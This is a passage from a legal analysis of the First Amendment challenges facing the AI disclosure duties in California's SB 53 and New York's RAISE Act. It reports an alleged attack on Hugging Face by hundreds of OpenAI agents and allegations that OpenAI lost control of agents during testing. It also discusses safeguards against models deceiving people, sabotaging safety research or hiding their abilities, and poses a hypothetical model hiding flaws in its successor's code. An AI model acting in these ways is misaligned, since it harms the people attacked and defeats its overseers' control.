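The challenger would next argue that the framework is not tied to any sale. It applies across a company's frontier models, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* calls it "enterprise-wide." A company must keep one posted even in a year when it releases no model. The law's supporters also describe a purpose that has little to do with customers. According to Ziosi, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that policymakers can write better laws later. A document written to educate legislators looks less like commercial speech than one written to inform buyers.

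If strict scrutiny applied, the states would also have to explain why the public needs to see the document. Section 1429 of New York's statute lets the state office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. A challenger would ask why New York didn't just require that and let the companies decide whether to publish them. The state could answer that officials can't evaluate every framework alone, and that outside researchers catch mistakes and broken promises. The dispute over OpenAI's framework, described below, supports that answer because an outside group raised the alarm.

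Publishing a framework could also give future plaintiffs statements to quote against the developer, a practical burden that legislators may not have considered. In the advocacy groups' suit to halt AI development at five companies, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own statements against them, including public warnings by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Those statements were voluntary, but a developer could argue that SB 53 makes it publish more material of the same kind, on a subject the state chose. The argument has limits, since food and drug companies also publish warnings that appear in lawsuits. It would be strongest for statements about what might happen and very weak for a description of who has access to a data center.

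### The states' reply

In a First Amendment case, one of California's better arguments would be how little the statute dictates. The company picks its own thresholds, mitigations and outside evaluators, and it may change all of them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 only requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune).

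The duty could be even easier to defend if a court read the statute to let a company that uses no thresholds simply say so. The statute refers to thresholds "used by" the developer, which could support that reading. The duty would then compel a factual answer about the company's practices, without making the company invent a view it doesn't hold. But a framework must also be something the company can implement, so the attorney general might well reject a one-page document that says the company has no thresholds and dismisses the subject.

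The reply also relies on the subject being the company's own product, unlike the supply-chain emissions in *Sanchez*. A developer trains its model, controls access to it before release, and decides what safeguards to add. Where it stores the model's weights is a fact about its own operations, just like how much gas it burns. The reply is less complete for misuse, because a threshold for bioweapons help depends partly on what strangers would do with the model's answers. But the company would be describing how much its model can help them, which it can test.

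California could point to investors to supply the missing transaction. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned in a filing for its stock offering that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that gives that warning can't easily claim that investors have no interest in how it manages the danger. This argument helps California but isn't decisive, because the Ninth Circuit blocked the law that required companies to describe their climate risks, which also matter to investors.

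### Whether earlier voluntary publication matters

The major developers published safety frameworks before either law passed, but they can still argue that the duty to publish one is compelled speech, because the choice to speak includes the choice to stop or to say less next time. Similarly, a newspaper that has endorsed a candidate in every election since 1950 could still object to a statute requiring it to endorse one.

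The Ninth Circuit's cases fit this view. Social media companies had published content policies long before California required reports on them, and many large companies had issued climate-risk reports before SB 261. The court sided with the challengers in both cases.

Prior publication still matters as evidence. It suggests that the burden is small, which is one of the conditions for *Zauderer* review. It also suggests that companies see a business reason to publish, perhaps to reassure customers, which supports the argument that frameworks are commercial speech. And a plaintiff whose framework has barely changed since 2024 would have a harder case, because a challenger has to show what it would write differently without the law.

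The same history lets challengers argue that the mandate is unnecessary. If nearly every company already publishes a framework, a judge may ask why the state needs to force anyone to do so, and *Sanchez* suggested encouraging voluntary disclosure of climate risk as an alternative to requiring it. New York's legislature tried to answer this argument by finding that voluntary reports are neither consistent nor sufficient across all developers, and it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures."

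The word "objective" helps the state because it implies facts. "Standardized" is riskier because the *X Corp.* court objected to making companies recast their practices in the state's terms, although readers can compare companies more easily when every document covers the same topics. New York would do better to explain that it standardized the list of topics and left the answers to the companies.

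The history of voluntary safety frameworks should help a state under intermediate scrutiny or *Zauderer* but do little under strict scrutiny. It is unlikely to determine which test applies.

### An example from OpenAI's framework

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The rule for such models and OpenAI's later explanation of it mix facts, promises and predictions in a few lines. The statements below are paraphrased from Nolan.

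| Statement | Where OpenAI made it | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company sorts models into risk categories, including "high" for cybersecurity. | Framework | Fact about its practice |
| Models with high cybersecurity risk get special safeguards. | Framework | Promise |
| The safeguards are designed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. | Framework | Fact about their purpose, with an implied prediction that they will help |
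| The safeguards are necessary only if the model can also operate independently over long periods. | Safety report for the model | Promise with a condition, based on a prediction about when models are dangerous |
| The model didn't show that ability in tests. | Statement to Fortune | Fact about test results |
| The model therefore lacks that ability. | Safety report for the model | Judgment |

OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure the ability it calls long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. So anyone with access to the tests could check the second-to-last statement in the table, but the last one requires an expert's opinion about what the tests missed.

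Only the first three statements come from the framework, and none is an estimate of the odds of a catastrophe or a claim that a model is safe. The central one is a promise, which is neither clearly a fact nor clearly an opinion. It most resembles a term of service or a warranty, in which a business says what it will do. Courts usually treat those as commercial speech. If most frameworks are like this one, California could credibly present the duty as a requirement to publish company policies.

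Safety frameworks still depend on predictions about risk. OpenAI wouldn't have a "high" category for cybersecurity unless it believed that some models could do serious damage, and a developer that disagreed would find it hard to write a similar rule honestly. A challenge would therefore be more persuasive from a skeptic of catastrophic risk than from a company that warns about it.

### Breaking a framework

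The same passage led to the first public accusation under SB 53. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" but said that its safety report had clarified the rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear rule before the release.

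The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action under SB 53 was known as of early December 2026.

The dispute shows how a company could violate the law without lying. Both states can seek penalties from a large developer that doesn't publish a compliant framework, doesn't follow its own framework, or violates the ban on materially false or misleading statements. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to that ban, so if OpenAI had honestly misread its own rule, California could still have argued that the company failed to follow it. Neither statute specifies how to count violations. Releasing a model without a promised safeguard might be one violation, or a state might try to allege another for each day the model remained available.

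Large penalties for broken promises may encourage companies to promise less. A developer that once planned to pause training at a certain threshold could instead write that it will "consider appropriate measures." That wording would probably still meet California's requirement to describe how the developer "approaches" the topic. New York's law requires detail that leaves less room for vague wording, which makes it more useful to readers and somewhat easier to challenge as compelled speech.

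### False statements

The ban on false statements restricts speech, so a court would analyze it differently from the duty to publish. The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading commercial speech, and states have long punished businesses for deceiving the public. A developer that said it had tested a model for bioweapons risk when it hadn't would have no serious constitutional defense.

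The ban isn't limited to product claims, though. It covers any materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, which could include an executive's remarks in an interview or in testimony against a bill. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices agreed that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false. If an executive said on a podcast that the chance of an AI catastrophe was zero, a state would have a weak case for a fine, even if most researchers thought the claim absurd.

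Securities law offers the states a way to narrow the ban. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A court could read the AI laws the same way, and the good-faith exception already supports that reading. The narrower rule against misdescribing compliance with a framework has little need for it, because compliance is largely a matter of fact.

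If a court struck down the publication duty because frameworks aren't commercial speech, the state would lose its simplest justification for policing what companies say in them. It could still punish fraud, but it might have to prove more than it would for a misleading advertisement.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days in July. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies."

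Bonta brought it under California's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law, although it sounds like an SB 53 case. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through the claims and lists none under SB 53. The penalties are much smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 of them to match the maximum for one SB 53 violation.

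The choice may be because SB 53's framework and false-statement rules concern catastrophic risk, and it would be hard to show that this attack came close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had already said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The internal policies in the complaint may also not have been part of the published framework. If they were, California could still have a claim that OpenAI violated the framework, because the duty to follow it doesn't depend on whether anyone was hurt.

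The suit could help either side in a First Amendment case. A challenger could cite it as proof that California can punish misleading safety claims and dangerous experiments without compelling anyone to publish a framework, which would be a serious argument under strict scrutiny.

California could reply that the same facts show why it needs disclosure. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In *Sanchez*, California couldn't show that companies routinely misled people about climate change. Proof that a leading developer gave false assurances about its testing would be early evidence of such a pattern in AI, but these are still allegations about one company. The state would also have to explain how a framework would have helped, since OpenAI already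 had one.

A company facing a penalty can raise the First Amendment as a defense, so the constitutional question could reach court without a developer suing first. The defense would be strongest if California sought a fine for an inadequate framework. OpenAI was accused in February of breaking a rule it had written itself, which would be a poor case for challenging the law.

### How the framework fares on the five questions

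| Question | Answer for the safety framework | Whom it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact or judgment? | Mostly practices and promises, with judgment about thresholds and internal use | The state, on most topics |
| Own conduct or others'? | Mainly the company's own, though misuse thresholds depend on what users might do | The state |
| Tied to a product or not? | Tied to the company's models, but not to a particular release or sale | Neither side clearly |
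| Own terms or the state's? | The company's rules, arranged under the state's topics and its definition of catastrophic risk | Neither side clearly |
| Published or filed confidentially? | Published | The challenger |

A challenger in California would have a better chance against particular topics the framework must cover than against the whole framework. It could probably persuade a judge to block the duty to justify changes, given what *X Corp.* held about reasons. A challenge to the topics on thresholds and on catastrophic risk from internal use seems to have roughly even odds. The topics on security, governance and outside evaluators should survive, because a company can answer them by describing what it does. The duty to follow the framework is less open to challenge than any of these.

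The practice topics are even safer from challenge in New York than in California, because the Second Circuit is more willing to uphold requirements to disclose facts. The thresholds would probably also have a somewhat better chance of surviving in New York, unless the state used the words "in detail" to make companies justify the thresholds they chose.

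## Release-time transparency reports and public risk summaries

When a large frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that lists product facts, such as the languages the model supports, and summarizes the company's assessment of whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. A court would probably uphold the requirement to disclose product facts with little difficulty, but the requirement to publish risk summaries may be the duty most open to constitutional challenge in either law.

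### What the report contains

The statutory text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) lists seven product facts and four subjects for the risk summaries. The sample answers below describe an invented model.

| Required item | Sample answer |
| --- | --- |
| **Product facts (all frontier developers)** | |
| Website, and a way for a person to contact the developer | A web address and a contact form |
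| Release date | March 3, 2027 |
| Languages | English, Spanish and 40 others |
| Types of output | Text, images and computer code |
| Intended uses | Programming, research and general assistance |
| General restrictions on use | No weapons development or malware |
| **Risk summaries (large frontier developers only)** | |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments under the company's framework | We tested whether the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. |
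| Results of those assessments | The model stayed below our threshold, and we consider the remaining risk low. |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | An outside laboratory tested the model for two weeks. |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Our safety board approved the release. |

Most of these answers are plain facts, even in the risk summaries. The constitutional problem is mainly in the results, where the sample answer combines a finding (the model stayed below the threshold) with an opinion (the remaining risk is low).

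A developer must publish the report when it "deploys" a model, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as making the model available to someone else to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a model to a laboratory mainly for evaluation doesn't count, so a company can bring in outside testers before it publishes anything. But the definition has no exception for small releases, so a developer that offered a model to only five business customers would apparently still have to post the full report publicly.

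### The product facts

The product facts resemble the information on a package. A customer who wants a chatbot for a Spanish-speaking call center needs to know whether the model supports Spanish, and an arms company needs to know whether the developer forbids military uses.

These disclosures are also easier to defend than the training-data summaries in *xAI v. Bonta*. The trial judge thought those summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. xAI could at least argue that describing its data might help competitors. A release date reveals nothing useful to competitors, and anyone with access to a model can find out which languages it handles.

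California told the Ninth Circuit in that case that its training-data law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That goal is vague, since it could justify almost any disclosure. For SB 53's product facts, the state could cite the more specific goals of protecting consumers and advancing competition, which appear in the legislature's findings and fit a list of features and restrictions well.

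The comparison with labels has limits. A federal judge recently temporarily blocked New Mexico from requiring a label on products intentionally made with PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment* reports that the judge thought the label's opponents probably had a valid free-speech objection. Whether a frying pan contains PFAS is a fact, so even a factual label can be open to a First Amendment challenge. But a PFAS label also suggests that the pan is dangerous, and Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be warier of disclosures that imply harm. A model's release date doesn't imply harm. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in California or New York.

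Of the required product facts, the list of intended uses is probably the most open to constitutional challenge. The others exist before the company reports them, but a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, so the company has to decide how to describe one. The description could also matter in a later lawsuit, because courts in product liability cases often consider how a manufacturer meant people to use its product. A developer that listed "health questions" might worry that a plaintiff would use the description against it.

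Even this item should survive a constitutional challenge, because the company can answer in a few general words and businesses routinely describe the purpose of their products. The training-data law also requires developers to explain how their data relates to the system's intended purpose, and xAI has not persuaded a judge to block that law.

Some restrictions on use touch on politics, such as a ban on using a model to write campaign propaganda. If a state made a developer explain what it considers propaganda, the duty would begin to resemble the one the Ninth Circuit blocked in *X Corp.* But SB 53 requires a developer to disclose only restrictions that apply generally, which the developer would have to tell its users about anyway if it wanted them to comply.

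A developer that gives its model away might have a better objection to the whole list. If a charity trained a frontier model and posted the weights for anyone to download, it would have no customers and perhaps no investors, so its report would be hard to classify as commercial speech. But few charities are likely to be able to afford to train a frontier model, and companies that release free models usually hope to make money from them in some way.

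### Is a summary of an assessment a fact?

The risk summaries are harder to classify, because a company's report of what it concluded about a model could be read as either a statement of fact about its past work or an opinion about the future.

California would argue that a risk summary is factual because SB 53 requires developers to summarize assessments they have already conducted under their own frameworks. According to Morrison Foerster, the Ninth Circuit in *Sanchez* contrasted climate predictions with factual reports of a company's past emissions. California could argue that a summary of a completed assessment is closer to a report of past emissions.

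The state could also cite the legislature's own description of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the final week of the session, explains that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures but requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, the state wants to know what companies do, not to make them hold any particular view.

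A 2023 decision by the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, supports this reading. The court rejected a First Amendment challenge to a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares, although it found other legal problems with the rule. Sokhansanj and Arnold list the rule among the laws that courts have reviewed under the lenient *Zauderer* test. A company's reasons for a buyback are about as subjective as its view of a risk, yet the court treated a report of them as factual.

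The developer can answer that a record of its opinion is still a statement of opinion. The government can't make people post their votes online, even though how they voted is a historical fact. X Corp. won its case even though it, too, already had views on what counted as hate speech. AEI, a think tank, quotes the court's concern that companies would be "implicitly opining" on how to moderate controversial content.

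The developer could add that the assessment may exist only because of the state. California makes a company write and follow a framework, and if that framework calls for an assessment, the company has to carry it out and publish a summary of the results. So the state makes the company form a view and then announce it. The business groups that challenged SB 253 couldn't make this argument about emissions, which companies produce whether or not the state requires them to measure and report them.

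I don't expect a court to accept either reading for the whole duty, because the correct reading varies from sentence to sentence within the summary.

The most important word here is "results," which could mean test results, such as the share of virology questions a model answered correctly, or the company's conclusion about the danger. A federal court can't rewrite a state law to save it, but it can adopt a narrow reading that the text readily allows. Reading "results" to mean test scores and whether the model crossed the company's own thresholds would remove much of the compelled opinion. But the statute requires the results of assessments "of catastrophic risks," and the most natural result of a risk assessment is a view about the risk.

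### Catastrophic risk and climate risk

In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit objected that SB 261, the law on climate-related financial risks, called for predictions about the future and value judgments about how climate change should influence a business. As quoted by WilmerHale, the court said the law demanded "subjective ideological assessments" and an answer to a "speculative and contested policy question."

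A risk summary involves predictions, such as "the model could help a trained biologist work faster." Depending on what the company has to write, it may also involve value judgments, such as "that risk is acceptable given the benefits." SB 53 doesn't expressly require a company to publish a value judgment, but without one, many companies would find it hard to explain their decision to release a model.

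Prediction alone may not have been enough to invalidate SB 261. If it were, many familiar disclosure rules would be vulnerable too. Public companies tell investors about risks that may never materialize, and drug companies warn about side effects that most patients won't have. Judges would probably look for a way to protect those rules, and California's best chance is to persuade them that the risk summaries are the same kind of disclosure.

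There are good reasons to think so:

- SB 261 asked how events in the world might hurt a company. SB 53 asks how a company's product might hurt people, which is what safety warnings have always been about.
- SB 261 required reports based on a framework from an international task force. SB 53 requires summaries of assessments under a framework that the developer wrote.
- Gibson Dunn, the law firm for the business groups, complained that SB 261 covered companies that had never sold a product in California. A risk summary is due only when a developer releases a model, so there is always a product, even if some of its users are elsewhere.

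Some of the predictions have also become less speculative. Since the attack on Hugging Face, developers assessing the risk of an AI cyberattack have had at least one real case to study, but nobody has comparable evidence about AI and biological weapons.

Calling the subject "product safety" won't settle the matter. Courts blocked cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, but the Ninth Circuit upheld Berkeley's cell phone notice even though people also disagreed about the dangers of phone radiation. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the court didn't think the notice made retailers "take sides in a heated political controversy."

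Berkeley required a notice that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose buyers to more radiation than federal guidelines allowed. The notice compared a product with an existing standard, without claiming that phones cause cancer. The warnings that failed came much closer to stating that a product was dangerous. A summary that compares a model's scores with a published threshold looks more like the phone notice, while one that estimates the chance of a mass killing looks more like the cancer warnings, except that the company chooses the estimate.

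Frontier AI has also become a political subject, as the president's order against state AI laws shows, but most of the dispute is about who should regulate it and how much. Few politicians would defend a chatbot that teaches people to make nerve gas. Loss of control is more divisive, because some experts consider it the main danger and others a fantasy. A developer challenging the summaries would do best to focus on that part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

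If a court applied strict scrutiny, a developer could base an argument on how SB 53 treats models used internally. The Assembly committee's analysis notes that legislators removed assessments of these models from the public disclosure requirements and had companies send confidential summaries to the state instead. A judge could ask why the same arrangement wouldn't work for released models. California could answer that the public is exposed to a released model and can't protect itself with a document it can't see. That answer is sensible, but under strict scrutiny the state would need evidence that people outside government use the public summaries to reduce the danger.

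### Rewriting a risk conclusion

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much of a risk summary a company could state as plain fact. Altman announced that the model had reached the "high" category for cybersecurity, but OpenAI was more careful in the card. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold but couldn't rule it out, and that it was treating the model as "high" as a precaution.

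Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "high" for cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI tested for this with hacking puzzles, known software vulnerabilities and simulated computer networks. The table contains a paraphrase of OpenAI's conclusion and a suggested version that reports only tests, thresholds and actions.

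| OpenAI's conclusion | Factual version | What readers lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model might be capable enough to meet the "high" threshold. | The threshold, the three kinds of test, and the model's score on each | Whether those scores would mean real danger for a well-defended target |
| There is no definitive evidence that it does. | A list of conditions the tests left out | How much the company thinks those gaps matter |
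| OpenAI is treating the model as "high" as a precaution. | A list of the safeguards OpenAI applied at release | Whether the company thought the safeguards were necessary or was just being careful |

The factual rewriting works for the tests and the safeguards but works badly for the threshold, because OpenAI defined the threshold as a real-world ability rather than a test score. Someone has to judge whether success on a simulated network means a model could break into a real bank. If OpenAI had set the threshold at 80 percent on a particular test, the factual version would lose almost nothing. But that would be a worse threshold, since a model could pass the test and still fail against a real target, or the reverse.

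Without the company's explanation of what it thinks they mean, a security researcher could still form an independent view from the scores, but a state legislator or a hospital's technology manager probably couldn't. That explanation is the most useful part of the summary for most people, and it is also the part a court is most likely to call an opinion.

If a court ruled that developers can't be compelled to publish their conclusions about risk, OpenAI could still publish its own. Companies explained their reasoning in system cards before SB 53 and could continue to do so voluntarily. The public would lose the most information about companies that prefer not to explain their reasoning, which are presumably the ones legislators were worried about.

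### Having no assessment, or rejecting the premise

The duty would compel less speech if a company could comply by reporting that it had made no assessment. SB 53 seems to leave some room for this, because it requires a summary of assessments conducted under the framework, and a company that conducted none has nothing to summarize. The committee's phrase "whether and how" also suggests that such a report can be enough.

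Companies have little room to avoid assessing their models. The framework has to cover how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and how it reviews assessments when deciding whether to release a model. If the framework promises an assessment before every release, a company that skips one has broken its own rules and can face a penalty. A company could try writing a framework that requires assessments only above a high threshold, and then report that its new model was below it. The attorney general might accept that for a minor update but would probably object if the company never assessed anything.

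A company can also publish an assessment while rejecting its premise. It might write, "We ran these tests because our customers asked for them. We don't believe that language models can cause a catastrophe." SB 53 doesn't forbid that, so it is quite different from a law that dictates a warning. But the company still has to discuss a subject it might prefer to avoid.

The ban on false statements makes this freedom riskier to use, because its exception covers only statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. A sincere but unreasonable opinion could fall outside it. A skeptical developer might then have to choose between publishing its real view at the risk of an investigation and adding cautious language it doesn't believe. This would give a challenger a strong argument, because the state would be requiring speech on a disputed subject and then deciding whether the answer was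 reasonable. California could weaken the objection by promising not to treat sincere opinions as false statements, but a court wouldn't have to rely on that promise.

### What redaction can and can't fix

Developers may redact secrets and dangerous details, which makes the risk summaries much less burdensome. For example, a developer that found a way to get bomb-making instructions out of its model can report that it found and fixed a weakness without publishing the method.

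Redaction does much less for a company that objects to being made to speak, because not wanting to give an opinion isn't a permitted reason to redact. The company can't remove an embarrassing conclusion unless publishing it would reveal a secret or endanger someone. A company may also redact to comply with other laws, but this doesn't help it invoke the First Amendment, which restricts governments and gives companies nothing to comply with.

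Redacting also creates a duty to speak, because the company has to describe what it removed and why. A typical notice might read, "We removed two paragraphs about our tests for nerve agents because they could help an attacker." Requiring this kind of factual statement about the company's own document shouldn't cause much constitutional difficulty. The company still has to be able to defend the redaction as "necessary."

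The redaction right would therefore help California after a court had decided that the summaries are commercial speech. It would be evidence that the duty isn't unduly burdensome under *Zauderer*, or that the state required no more disclosure than it needed under intermediate scrutiny. But it does almost nothing to show that a prediction about catastrophe is commercial speech.

### New York's version

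Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical. New York's requirement of a description "in detail" applies to the safety framework, not to the risk summaries. It could still affect the summaries indirectly, because a company that has to write a more detailed framework may commit to more assessments and then have more to summarize.

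The more important difference is DIGIT's power to make rules, which DWT calls broad. DIGIT could define "results" as test scores and comparisons with the company's own thresholds, which would make the summaries much easier to defend. It could also ask every company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which would make a lawsuit likely. In California, a narrower reading would have to come from the attorney general or a court.

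### The five questions

| Question | Product facts | Risk summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact or judgment? | Fact, with a little judgment about intended uses | Tests, outside evaluators and steps taken are facts; conclusions about risk are judgments |
| Own conduct or others'? | The company's own product | The company's own model and tests, but the danger often depends on what attackers would do |
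| Tied to a product or not? | Closely tied | Tied to a particular release, though written partly to inform the public and legislators |
| Own terms or the state's? | The company's answers to a simple list | The company's own assessments, of a risk that the state defined |
| Published or filed confidentially? | Published | Published |

A challenge to the duty to disclose product facts would very probably fail in either state. The duty's only weakness is that the facts must be published, and that alone is unlikely to invalidate a list this ordinary.

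A court would probably uphold the parts of the risk summary duties that require a company to report whether outside evaluators took part and what other steps it completed. It would probably also uphold a duty to report test results if the state required only the results. A California developer that objected to publishing conclusions about how dangerous its model is would have a somewhat better than even chance of getting an early order blocking that requirement, mainly because of the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Sanchez*. In New York the chance looks a little below even, since that decision doesn't bind judges there and DIGIT could still narrow the duty before anyone has to comply.

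## Incident reports and other filings made to the state

California and New York also require developers to file reports with state officials, most of which the public will never read. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, and large ones must also regularly summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Courts are usually more willing to let a state require reports to a regulator than statements to the public, which should protect nearly all of the incident-reporting duty. The internal-use summaries are more open to challenge because they require forecasts, and the Ninth Circuit has already blocked one duty to write confidential forecasts.

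### What companies file

An incident report consists of a few short answers, including why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. Deception by a model can qualify even if nobody gets hurt. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page of the state's Office of Emergency Services links to a secure portal for these reports. Members of the public can also report incidents there, but they aren't required to.

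The internal-use summaries concern models that a company's own staff or software agents use, often before release. For example, a developer might let an unreleased model write much of its successor's code, then assess whether the model could hide a dangerous flaw in that code. The developer would cover that assessment in its next summary to the state. Neither statute says what a summary must contain.

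| | Incident report | Internal-use summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who files it | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| What it describes | Something that has happened | Something that might happen |
| Must officials review it? | Yes | The statutes don't say |
| Whom can officials send it to? | CA: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies<br>NY: other government bodies | CA: the statute lists no one<br>NY: other government bodies |

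Both states shield these filings from public-records requests, although a citation error in New York's law leaves some doubt about whether its summaries are covered. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the California legislature explains that the filings may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. California restricts access to internal-use filings to staff with "a specific need to know," while New York restricts it to authorized staff.

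Officials can still share incident reports within government, though CalMatters (2025) notes that they may redact the reports first. If California sent one to a federal agency, that copy would fall under federal records law, which has its own exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. Someone suing a developer over an injury could also ask the developer for its copy of the report, because an exemption from records requests isn't a privilege in court.

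The anonymized totals that both states must produce each year may not do much to conceal companies' identities either. So few companies train frontier models that readers might guess which one had "one incident involving internal use."

### Why reports to regulators meet less resistance

A factory that reports a chemical leak to an inspector isn't taking a public position on chemicals. Its customers don't read the report, and it doesn't have to endorse a message it dislikes. Governments also depend on mandatory reports to collect taxes, investigate plane crashes and track workplace injuries, so a judge would hesitate to adopt a rule that put all of those reporting requirements in doubt.

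Some courts have relied on this difference. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a lawyer's claim that a tax form about large cash payments compelled speech, because the form required him to give information to the government, not to spread a message to the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit let the Securities and Exchange Commission demand a list of an investment manager's holdings and stressed that the agency was the only audience. Neither ruling binds judges in California or New York, but both states would cite them.

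Confidentiality doesn't guarantee that a filing requirement is constitutional, though. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's rule that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names confidential, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the forms online, and it rarely used them to start investigations. The case concerned donors' freedom to support a cause without exposure, which isn't at stake when a developer reports a security failure, but it suggests that a judge may ask what officials do with the documents they collect.

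Both states can defend incident reports more easily than internal-use summaries. Officials must review every incident report from a developer, and they may need to respond by warning a hospital or calling the police. The statutes give them no particular task for the summaries. California could argue that the summaries give it early warning of dangers inside laboratories that nobody outside can see, but that argument would be stronger if the state showed that someone reads them.

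The biggest obstacle for the states is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that companies assess harm to children, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. An internal-use summary is similar because a company must evaluate a danger and tell the state its conclusion. But the subject is quite different, since an AI model sabotaging its developer's code has nothing to do with what the public may read or say.

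An incident report can also give the attorney general evidence against the company that files it. That isn't a strong constitutional objection, because corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination.

### Oregon's drug-price reports

The Ninth Circuit considered reports to a regulator at length in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, which Judge Bernal relied on when he refused to block California's training-data law. The case concerned a 2018 Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report certain price increases to a state agency and explain the factors behind each one. According to PYMNTS, the state may post the information online, but may disclose trade secrets only if it decides that doing so is in the public interest.

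PhRMA, the drug industry's main trade group, sued in 2019 and won before a trial judge in February 2024. A divided Ninth Circuit panel reversed on August 26, 2025. It acknowledged that a report to the government doesn't usually propose a sale, but held that these reports were commercial speech because they contained "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market. It then upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, accepting that the reports would reduce the information gap between sellers and buyers.

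In that ruling, the court didn't require studies showing that price reporting lowers drug prices, so California might not need studies showing that incident reporting prevents catastrophes. Oregon's law also requires companies to give reasons, a kind of requirement the court had treated with suspicion in *X Corp.* California could therefore cite the ruling to defend both its confidential filings and its requirement that developers justify changes to their safety frameworks.

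How far the ruling protects those filings depends on how a court reads it. *What you don't know can hurt you*, from the legal newsletter partoftheappeal, reads it to mean that government reporting requirements face strict scrutiny only if they demand a political or ideological statement. On that reading, incident reports are safe. The summaries probably are too, unless a judge considers a forecast about AI escaping human control "ideological," a word the same court used about climate forecasts in *Sanchez*. PhRMA's petition to the Supreme Court (2026) describes a narrower rule, under which intermediate scrutiny applies to reporting requirements about specific products.

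The narrower rule would be less useful to California. An internal-use summary may concern a model that the company never sells. Customers won't read the summary, so it can't help them choose a product or negotiate a price. Confidentiality therefore makes the filing less burdensome for the company but also less like commercial speech, so California would have to rely more on the general power of regulators to collect information.

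### The petition to the Supreme Court

In February 2026, PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day* (No. 25-1018) because Oregon's agency has a new director. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026) shows that Oregon at first declined to respond. The Court requested a response on March 30, which usually means that at least one justice is interested.

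Four days earlier xAI had filed its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (Burnham, Mehes, Nickas and colleagues, 2026). The company argues that the Ninth Circuit's approach "has no clear limiting principle," since almost any fact about a product might interest a buyer, such as how Rolex sets its prices or whether a carmaker privately thinks a rival's SUV is better. xAI also complains that the trial judge in its own training-data case felt bound by the Oregon ruling.

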